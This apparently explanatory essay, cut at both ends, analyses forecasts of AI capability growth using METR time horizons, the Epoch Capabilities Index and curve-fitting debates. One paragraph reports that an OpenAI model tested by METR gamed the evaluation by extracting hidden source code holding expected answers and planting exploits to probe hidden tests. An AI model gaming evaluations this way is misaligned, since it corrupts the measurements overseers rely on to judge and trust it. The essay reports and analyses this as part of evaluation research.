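| METR, November 2026 | latest trend | 3.6 months | 10× |

If models can do a week's work today, in two years they would be able to do about 12 weeks' work at the first growth rate, two years' work at the November rate and nearly six years' work at the January rate.

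The January estimate came with a revised task suite, on which METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR warned that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. This correction has little effect on the trend. At 89 days per doubling, horizons double about eight times in two years, and lowering the final point by 20% removes only a third of one doubling, which raises the doubling time to about 93 days.

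The increase from 89 days to 3.6 months (about 110 days) is therefore too large for this correction alone to explain. But it isn't good evidence of a slowdown either, since METR changed the tasks between the two estimates. *METR Time Horizons* had already put the doubling time of recent models at about 3.5 months using the January data, so the result also depends on which models are used to fit the trend.

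A single model's horizon is much less certain than the trend. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range that covers more than a year of progress at the November rate. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few failures from which to estimate its upper limit. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A critic in *how to game the metr plot* complains that an interval of roughly 2 to 20 hours for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 allows no reliable conclusions. A reply there points out that the exponential trend doesn't depend on using a logistic curve to relate success to task length, because many other curves give the same trend. Both are right, because errors in individual horizons partly average out over several years of models, but not in a comparison of two recent ones.

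### The November 2026 update

METR published a replacement for its old chart on 20 November 2026, after its task suite had become too easy for the newest models. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks.

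The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the report, the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its own researchers, who scored the designs, considered none of them useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America attributes much of the contrast to training. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success as it practises. This works best when a program can check the answer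 at once. It is harder to apply to a choice of research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

The judgment tests show that models are behind on such work but not how fast they are catching up. A model scores zero if all its designs fail, and a much weaker model would score the same, so developers could make a lot of progress before the first useful design appeared. Judgment may follow the trend on checkable tasks after a delay, or it may follow a slower trend of its own, and a score of zero is consistent with both. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, wasn't surprised by the results and said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

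### Errors in the human times

The time horizon can be no more accurate than the human completion times it is based on. METR counts only successful human attempts, and acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the resulting times are probably longer than an expert familiar with the work would need. The times for the longest tasks are the least certain. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

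In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between engineers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because a task that some engineers fail is longer than the successful engineers' times suggest. Uncertainty in the human times also widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

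If every human time is too short by a factor of 2.3, every horizon is too short by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, correcting this moves each point up by log₂ 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, so the line shifts but its slope stays the same. At 3.6 months per doubling, the corrected line reaches any given horizon a little over four months earlier. That difference is tolerable in a forecast of when models will manage month-long tasks, but a factor of 2.3 is too large an error for an employer who wants to know what a model can do today.

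This protection disappears if the error grows with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler points out one way this could happen: METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, and the public data can't rule that out. Suppose the recorded time is right for a one-minute task but only half of what a comparable engineer would need for a task recorded at 1,024 minutes. There are ten recorded doublings between the two tasks but eleven true ones, so if the error grows steadily in between, the true doubling time is about 9% shorter than the chart shows. If experts overestimate long tasks, the true doubling time is instead longer than the chart shows. The November suite extends much further into lengths that METR has to estimate, so this kind of error matters more for the latest doubling time than for the early ones.

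### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks can't measure progress for long. A new one starts with every model near zero and ends with every model near 100%. Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty using item response theory, the statistics that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and fits both to the scores through the formula

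expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Models that took different tests can share a scale as long as enough other models link the tests.

As Nguyen and Fithian explain, the time horizon uses the same kind of statistics as the ECI, but METR ties difficulty to human time, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores. This lets the ECI cover many more benchmarks, but its unit means little on its own. Readers have to look up the benchmarks to learn what a model with ten more points can do that its predecessor couldn't.

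The two measures describe the same progress very differently:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | 167 |

The last horizon comes from the new suite and is only roughly comparable with the others. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon grew 600-fold, while the ECI rose by a third. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is a straight line on a linear scale.

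The formulas show why both can be true. Since α = β·log₂ h, METR's logistic curve becomes

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

This has the same form as Epoch AI's formula, with log₂ h replacing capability and log₂ t replacing difficulty. The ECI therefore behaves like the logarithm of a time horizon. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, or 2.8 times a year, and grows sevenfold over the year. This is close to METR's own recent figures.

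The agreement is some evidence that the trend isn't limited to METR's few hundred tasks. Both measures also sped up at about the same time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the ECI has risen about twice as fast since early 2024 as before. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR found a similar doubling of pace inside Anthropic, again on well-specified tests. But the ECI also consists largely of tests a program can score, so it can't show whether progress on other kinds of work has kept up.

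### Linear or exponential

Whether AI capability grows linearly or exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. For example, Epoch AI could replace every capability score C with 2^(C/5). Models would keep their ranking, but a steady gain of 14 points a year would become sevenfold annual growth. Since the formula could be rewritten to predict the same benchmark results from the new scores, no test result could show that one scale is correct.

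In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that most claims about the speed of AI progress fail because benchmarks don't provide an interval scale. On an interval scale, one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" require such a scale, but one extra point on a benchmark may reflect a trivial gain or a great one. Claims of acceleration have the same weakness, because stretching the scale unevenly can change whether a growth curve looks straight or bent.

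Lewis is right about capability in the abstract, but forecasters can often do without that abstraction. A statement such as "by the end of 2027 a model will complete half of the tasks that take a programmer a month" means the same on any scale, as does a statement about which of two models is better. The time horizon is also measured in hours of skilled work, which people care about directly because those hours cost money. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) supports the measure because its unit makes very different tasks comparable, and argues that the clear trend suggests it measures something real.

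The choice of scale still determines what a forecaster treats as steady progress. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 37 hours longer than that of GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier. A forecaster who assumes the same gain in hours by default expects a horizon of 77 hours after another 13 months, while one who assumes the same multiple expects more than 500 hours. Both can claim to assume only that progress continues as before. On the ECI, the first forecast amounts to a gain of about 5 points, which would look like a sharp slowdown after the 17 points gained in the previous 13 months. The second would look like a continuation of the recent pace.

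The best reason to prefer the constant multiple is that it fits the past, when horizons never grew by a steady number of hours for long. The record alone doesn't explain why. Feedback is one possible explanation, since AI models now help develop their successors. According to Mother Jones, METR attributes most of the faster progress at Anthropic to that help. But there the feedback sped up growth, so it doesn't explain why the multiple would stay constant.

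The scale also affects how capability seems to depend on its inputs. If the horizon follows a power law in training compute, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in compute. The ECI would then show "diminishing returns" and the horizon steady returns, though both describe the same relationship. A forecaster who infers slowing progress from the linear ECI, or runaway progress from the exponential horizon, is mistaking a property of the scale for a fact about progress.

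### Unequal steps between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's straight-line formula assumes that doubling a task's length always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a curve f(log₂ t), shared by all the AI models, that could take any shape as long as longer tasks never became easier. In a fuller version, they also estimated each task's difficulty separately, allowing for related tasks to be similar in difficulty.

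The resulting curve rises almost in a straight line for most task lengths but is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger improvement. The fitted curves also predicted results left out of the fitting more accurately than the straight line did.

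A made-up case shows how this can mislead. Suppose lengthening the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes one unit of ability, and lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes three. If developers add one unit a year, the horizon grows tenfold in the first year and about 2.2-fold in each of the next three. The plot would show a sharp slowdown after the first year, even though ability grew by the same amount every year.

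This weakens conclusions drawn from 2023 and 2024, when the best models' horizons passed through the flat stretch. It affects the recent trend less, because the best models' horizons have been above 30 minutes since o1, and in that range equal multiples of task length seem to be roughly equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They recommend that anyone who extends the method to longer tasks publish the curve relating human time to AI difficulty along with the horizons. For tasks of a week or more, where few models have yet succeeded, another flat stretch or a steep one could distort the trend without anyone noticing.

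### How realistic the tasks are

The longest-running complaint about METR's chart concerns the tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because the tasks are so unlike real jobs. He relies partly on METR's own list of differences. A program has to be able to score each task, which excludes most work that depends on taste or judgment. None of the tasks involves dealing with other agents, few limit the resources a model may use, and few penalize a single mistake. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. According to Transformer, the newsletter that published his article, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks.

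METR replies that messiness affects the level of measured capability more than the trend. It rated its tasks on 16 features that make real work messy and found similar, though noisier, trends on various subsets of its tasks. It also found exponential growth in other domains. Witkin responds, in a comment in Transformer, that those other benchmarks have the same faults: annotators guessed many of the human completion times, the tasks are no more realistic, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of them. He is right that benchmarks with shared faults can't confirm one another. But shared faults don't show that progress on realistic work is slower, and only measurements of such work can settle that.

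AI companies have begun to publish data on how well AI agents perform. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents inside the company complete research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

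Naam concludes from such data that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. After allowing for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, he puts the 80% time horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons that forecasters infer from the ECI are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR had expected a gap, though a smaller one, because an expert may finish a task up to ten times faster than the general programmers it timed.

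If the gap stayed constant, the trend would still hold for real work, but with a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would trail the benchmark by a year and a half. Naam's stronger objection is that the gap is widening. The evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. The strength of that evidence depends on the choice of 80%.

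### The 50% bar

Critics doubt that a 50% horizon is a good measure of usefulness, since a worker who failed at half of all assignments would not keep the job. A reader commenting on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* puts the success rate needed for unsupervised commercial use at 95–99.9%. With β = 0.6, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of about 8 hours at 80% and only 12 minutes at 99%. The same reader grants that a 50% success rate can be transformative when a person checks the results and discards the failures.

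There are statistical reasons to measure the horizon at 50% success. METR's curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately (METR, 2026). When a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve can flatten and lower the model's 80% horizon, even if the model hasn't become worse at anything. The 99% horizon would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that any fixed success threshold understates progress, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. A fairer measure would be the task length at which a model becomes less reliable than a person. If the model's success rate falls no faster than the person's, the two curves may never cross, in which case the horizon is infinite.

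OpenAI's figures show how much the growth rate depends on the required success rate. Placing its two groups of tasks at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric middle of each range, and drawing METR's curve through the two success rates gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises from about 13 minutes to 16, close to Naam's adjusted figure for OpenAI, and at that pace would take a year and a half to double. Success improved in both groups, but the log-odds improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve.

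Two points are weak evidence for a curve, especially for the 80% horizon, which is far shorter than the tasks in either group. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the same seven months of data support fast exponential growth at one success rate and slow growth at the other. Anyone who extrapolates a time horizon has to say which success rate the forecast needs, because a model may become useful years earlier if a person can easily catch its failures than if it has to work alone.

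## Which curve fits the capability record

METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of its time horizons, which assumes exponential growth, but other curves fit the same data almost as well. Some level off within a year or two and others steepen without limit, so the choice of curve can matter more to a forecast than the exact growth rate.

### Why an early sigmoid looks exponential

The simplest sigmoid is the logistic curve,

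y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the inflection point and r is the growth rate at the start. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it barely matters, and the curve almost coincides with the exponential E(t) = Ke^(r(t − t₀)). The gap between the two curves depends only on how close the sigmoid is to its ceiling, and so does the fall in its growth rate:

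y / E = 1 − y/K

growth rate of y = r(1 − y/K)

At 1% of its ceiling, a logistic curve is 1% below the exponential it initially follows, and its proportional growth rate is 99% of the original. At 10% of the ceiling, it is still only 10% below the exponential, and its growth rate is 90% of the original. At the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by half.

Take a quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles every year:

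| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 204 | 250 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 14 | 942 | 6,210 | 16,384 |

In year 6, the three curves are within about 6% of one another, and no measure of AI capability is precise enough to distinguish them. In year 14, the highest is 17 times the lowest.

The ceiling of a logistic curve is hard to estimate from early data. Suppose a forecaster knows the early growth rate exactly, measures the latest value to within 20%, and finds it right on the exponential. The true value could still be 20% lower, which would put the ceiling at five times the present level, or there could be no ceiling at all. In practice, the ceiling is even harder to estimate, because forecasters have to estimate the growth rate from the same noisy data, and a slightly higher rate with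 a lower ceiling gives nearly the same curve.

A logistic curve gives little warning before its inflection point. It takes just over three of its original doubling times to climb from a tenth of its ceiling to half. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the curve would go from a slowdown too small to see to its inflection point in about 11 months. A straight record on a logarithmic plot is therefore weak evidence against a sigmoid. Anyone who claims to know the ceiling long before the inflection point must be relying on something other than the shape of the curve.

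### The claim that growth has already turned

In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that the capability record isn't exponential even over short periods. The conference version of their paper is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026). METR had reported that sigmoids fitted to its data have inflection points only in the distant future. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 frontier models and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so its typical error was about three and a half times smaller.

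The record around that date did look like a slowdown. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed METR's horizons at the time as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, which implies a doubling time of six or seven months. One reader in that discussion took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the superexponential curve in AI 2027, which showed about four hours by the end of the year. The reader was right about 2025, but growth soon picked up. On the chart Naam reproduces, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours at 80% success in early 2026.

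The two mean squared errors are much weaker evidence than they seem. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so when researchers fit both by the same rule to the same points, the logistic can't do worse. Its extra parameter also lets it fit noise in the data. A fair comparison would test both curves on models released after the fit, but Ge and colleagues measured the errors on the same models they used for fitting.

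Ge and colleagues also measured errors in units of time, while METR fits its line to the logarithms of time horizons. Suppose a curve is 25% too high for both a model with a four-minute horizon and one with a four-hour horizon. The errors are one minute and 60 minutes, so after squaring, the second counts 3,600 times as much as the first. On a logarithmic scale, they would count equally. A comparison in units of time therefore depends almost entirely on the newest few models, and it favours a curve fitted to minimise errors in time over a line fitted to minimise errors in logarithms. Ge and colleagues concede in their discussion of limitations that the comparison isn't fair.

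### Base ability times reasoning ability

The second model is more interesting because it gives a reason for growth to slow. It treats capability as the product of two abilities, each following its own sigmoid. Base ability comes from larger models trained on more data. Reasoning ability comes from later training that teaches a model to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. The estimated inflection point for base ability is 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September. For reasoning ability it is 6 June 2026. On this account, growth in base ability was starting to slow when reasoning became the main source of progress, and growth in reasoning ability was about to slow too.

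Ge and colleagues support this with a theorem about any number of technologies. In the theorem, each technology follows a logistic curve, the inflection points come at equal intervals, and capability is the product of all the curves. The theorem gives upper and lower bounds on that product. Capability grows exponentially before the first inflection point, and its growth slows at each one. After the last, capability can grow at most fourfold.

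The growth rates of multiplied factors add, and a logistic factor nearly stops growing once it is well past its inflection point. If each technology is a logistic factor with early growth rate r, their product grows at roughly r times the number of technologies that haven't yet passed their inflection points. With five technologies that each contribute 0.2 a year, growth starts at 1.0 a year and falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and finally zero as they level off one by one.

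With a fixed set of technologies, growth on a logarithmic plot can only slow. If researchers add new technologies about as fast as old ones level off, the total can grow at a roughly steady rate. The theorem therefore allows exponential growth to continue, but only while researchers keep adding technologies.

The aircraft speed record has the shape the theorem describes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, three or four generations of engines, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, each improved until it reached its limits and a better kind replaced it. The sequence stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next kind of engine. An engineer and an economist together might have predicted that plateau, but only from what they knew about engines and budgets.

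Ge and colleagues don't claim comparable knowledge about AI. They say their model produces a plateau by construction unless there is a breakthrough, and they leave it to others to judge whether one as large as reasoning is likely. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown that abilities multiply in this way, and that base ability could itself be broken down into data, architecture and training methods. That last point weakens the forecast considerably. The plateau looks close because the model has only two large technologies, one exhausted and the other near its inflection point. If there were a dozen smaller ones at different stages, the same mathematics would give a long, gradual slowdown, or none as long as new ones kept arriving.

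### The horizons that came next

The single sigmoid predicts a ceiling that can be checked against later models. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, which this fit places in June 2025. The longest horizon then was between o3's 92 minutes and Grok 4's 110, so the ceiling should be roughly three to four hours. METR later revised its task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion gives four to five hours.

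METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, near that limit, but the interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes was wide enough to be consistent with the sigmoid. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the same month as the paper, had a horizon of 12 hours, with an interval starting at five hours. Astral Codex Ten relays a plot in which the next model released after the analysis departs from the curve. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's newer suite.

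A ceiling of a few hours is therefore no longer plausible, and neither is linear growth, the milder possibility that Ge and colleagues raise in their conclusion. The best horizon rose by about nine hours in the six months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and by about 28 hours in the next seven months.

The model with two abilities is harder to reject because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and only then levels off. Horizons doubled about every four months from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra, with no sign of a plateau. But only one of those two AI models came out after the predicted turn, and a sigmoid keeps rising for some time after its inflection point. Another year of AI models would be enough to show which curve fits better.

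Ge and colleagues say in their abstract that their aim is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the existing exponential forecasts are. They also call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The title of the conference version is much bolder. Judged by the stated aim, they have a point, since a researcher in early 2026 could draw a respectable curve through METR's data that ended in a plateau. The curve failed within weeks, which also illustrates the fragility, because it shows that a close fit to past horizons was a poor guide to later ones.

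Forecasters often predict too early that a trend will level off. Astral Codex Ten gives two other cases. Solar power forecasters expected installations to level off year after year, but growth continued at about the same rate. United Nations demographers repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to flatten, but they kept falling. Both trends have to bend eventually, and South Korea's birth rate may have done so last year, but knowing this did not help the forecasters predict when it would happen.

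### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI ran the kind of test that Ge and colleagues had left out. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), its researchers fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and scored each curve on models that it hadn't seen. In the formulas below, y is the capability score and t is time in years:

| Curve | Formula or rule | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant rate |
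| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Jump and change of rate |
| Broken line | At most one break, placed by the fit | Change of rate |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Constant doubling time for the part above a |
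| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at a finite date |

One of the four measures is the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. For that measure, a single line in the table means that the horizon itself grows exponentially, and an exponential means that the horizon's growth rate also grows exponentially. None of the eight curves levels off, so the comparison is about whether progress had sped up and has little bearing on how it might end.

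The other three measures are the ECI and two indices, one that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. In WeirdML, a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates a forecaster's position. The researchers fit each curve to the models released up to some date, predicted the scores of later models, and recorded the errors. Then they added the next model to the fitting data and repeated the process. The first window ended in June 2024 for the ECI and in January 2024 for METR's horizons. Before looking at the results, the researchers chose the error over the following six months as their main criterion. Predicting further ahead would be closer to what forecasters need, but the record is too short for many longer tests.

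They also prepared the data in four ways. One keeps only models that set a new record, and another keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two convert the records into daily values, partly so that a company doesn't seem to be moving faster because it splits the same progress into more releases. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

On the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index, progress since 2023 clearly accelerated rather than following a single straight line. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

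Epoch AI is careful about attributing the speed-up to "reasoning". Within the same few months, developers began to train models to reason in writing, expanded reinforcement learning, and spent more computation on each answer, so the fit can't show which of these changes caused it.

Developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at problems with five attempts and no tools, like those in WeirdML, the exception. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. This pattern suggests that the speedup is limited to work that companies can train on directly, and that harder-to-check work is still improving at roughly the old rate. However, the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a change of slope would be hard to detect even if there was one.

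The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. Each fit used only earlier models, but Epoch AI already knew in 2026 that the distinction between reasoning models and others mattered. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to, so nobody could have used the curve that best describes the record to predict the speed-up.

### Why steeper curves remain possible

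For each single measure, several accelerating curves did about as well as the split. Epoch AI tested how secure each ranking was by leaving out one model at a time, or a tenth of the daily values. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Because several curves qualified, Epoch AI could establish that progress had sped up but couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

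A made-up score shows why. One version of it rises by 7 points a year for two years and then by 15. The other follows the quadratic 3t + 2t²:

| Year | Broken line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 29 | 27 |
| 4 | 44 | 44 |
| 4.5 | 51.5 | 54 |
| 6 | 74 | 90 |

Over the first four years, the two curves never differ by more than 2 points, and their forecasts from year 4 differ by only 2.5 points after six months. Ordinary differences between companies' models could easily hide a gap that small. Two years after the forecast, the gap is 16 points, which is roughly a ninefold difference in the length of task a model can complete, by the rule of thumb that five ECI points double the 80% horizon.

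An independent analysis of METR's data reached much the same conclusion. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes for the growth of a model's underlying ability, on a scale where steady gains in ability mean exponential growth in the horizon. All four fitted the data about equally well. Three of them give these dates for a 50% horizon of a given length:

| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
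|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The fourth curve is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability, and it almost never reaches either mark. For the linear curve, the 95% interval for 125-year tasks runs from June 2031 to October 2033, or 28 months. Switching to the quadratic moves the central date by 31 months. The interval around a fitted line therefore leaves out uncertainty about which curve to use, which is at least as large as the uncertainty it includes. The analysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The data did not shift the date assumed beforehand, so METR's record can't support a prediction of such a date or rule one out.

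A METR researcher replied that the series goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that the more sharply curved shapes would probably fit those early years badly. With the older models added, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, but the longer series had a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well. METR had already found that, on its revised task suite, the whole record since 2019 has a doubling time of 196 days and follows a straight line slightly less closely than it did on the earlier suite.

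Results from new models would show sooner which curve fits, but the newest models are the hardest to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it planted exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated those attempts, so the result could fit either a curve that bends up or one that stays straight.

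### A jump, a new slope, or both

A level shift and a change of slope are easy to confuse soon after they happen, but they lead to very different forecasts. If reasoning had only given every model's score a one-time increase, horizons would have returned to the old doubling time from a higher starting point. Epoch AI found both a level shift and a change of slope, which helps explain a puzzle about the date of the break.

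In a comment on the reanalysis of METR's data, the data-science student Korenblit fitted a line with one bend, which fell in early 2024, months before the first reasoning model. A sudden jump in scores can make the fitted bend come too early. If a score rises by 7 points a year, jumps by 4 points in September 2024 and then rises by 15 points a year, two connected lines can match the later scores only if they bend before the jump. The second line rises 8 points a year faster than the first, so it has to start half a year early, in March, to make up the 4 points. Reasoning models could therefore still be the cause of an early bend, though progress could also have begun to speed up for some other reason.

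METR's data alone provide only modest evidence for the bend. A method that blends the predictions of competing curves gave Korenblit's broken line 64% of the weight and a straight line the rest. Korenblit calls this a lean and not a clear win. Some of the apparent speed-up in METR's series may also come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, which the best models' horizons crossed in 2023 and 2024. The flat stretch can't explain all of the speed-up, because the ECI and the mathematics index also sped up, and neither relies on human completion times.

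The same ambiguity now applies to a possible second break. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the company's internal capability index. Naam reports that METR estimated the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the scores and found that they also fit well with a one-off jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Both readings include some lasting acceleration, but the second includes less, and the difference compounds in forecasts that run for years.

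### The default after a structural break

The reasoning-model break is the best-supported structural break in the capability record. Separate straight lines before and after it fit the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon reasonably well. Progress since the break has been fairly steady. OpenAI's own version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's estimate, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The small difference could reflect the choice of models and dates as easily as a further speed-up.

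This record supports a weaker default than the one forecasters usually state. The growth rate was steady within periods but changed between them, so an extrapolation works well until the next break and can then go badly wrong. If time horizons had kept METR's original doubling time of 207 days from GPT-4 onwards, the longest would have been about five hours by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's was about eight times that. A forecaster who had used only the slower years before the break would have missed by more.

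The rate since the break is the natural choice for forecasting the next year, because an average since 2019 combines two periods with different rates and describes neither well. But that rate is based on only about two years of models, so one unusual release can noticeably change the slope. For tasks more like WeirdML than competition mathematics, there is little evidence for a faster rate, and the older rate is still plausible.

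Longer-range forecasts depend on why the rate changed. In Lange's accelerator pedal example, the new training methods of 2024 correspond to a change in the engine. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster rate is temporary and will probably fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. Like a company's share of the world's chips, that share cannot exceed 100%. If reinforcement learning starts with 1% of a developer's compute and grows 25-fold a year while the total grows fivefold, its share reaches 25% after two years and would pass 100% before the end of the third. From then on, it can grow only as fast as the total.

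METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months shows no clear sign of that slowdown yet. If the argument is right, the next change in the trend will be a slowdown, even without intervention, because developers will have finished shifting compute to the method that last sped it up. A new method could raise the rate again before then. The fitted curves don't show which will happen first, so a forecast several years ahead needs a wider range than the statistical interval around any one curve.

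## What slower compute growth or a pause does to capability forecasts

Training compute will probably grow more slowly towards 2030, if only because larger projects take longer to build, as Epoch AI argues in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The effect on capability depends on how closely capability is tied to compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) conclude in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the two are tied very closely. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

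### From compute growth to horizon growth

The model has two equations. The first makes the horizon h depend on training compute C multiplied by A, a measure of how good the algorithms are:

h = F(A·C)

Better algorithms count as extra compute, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. The function F can take any smooth form. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when A·C rises by 1%. Since the growth rates of multiplied factors add,

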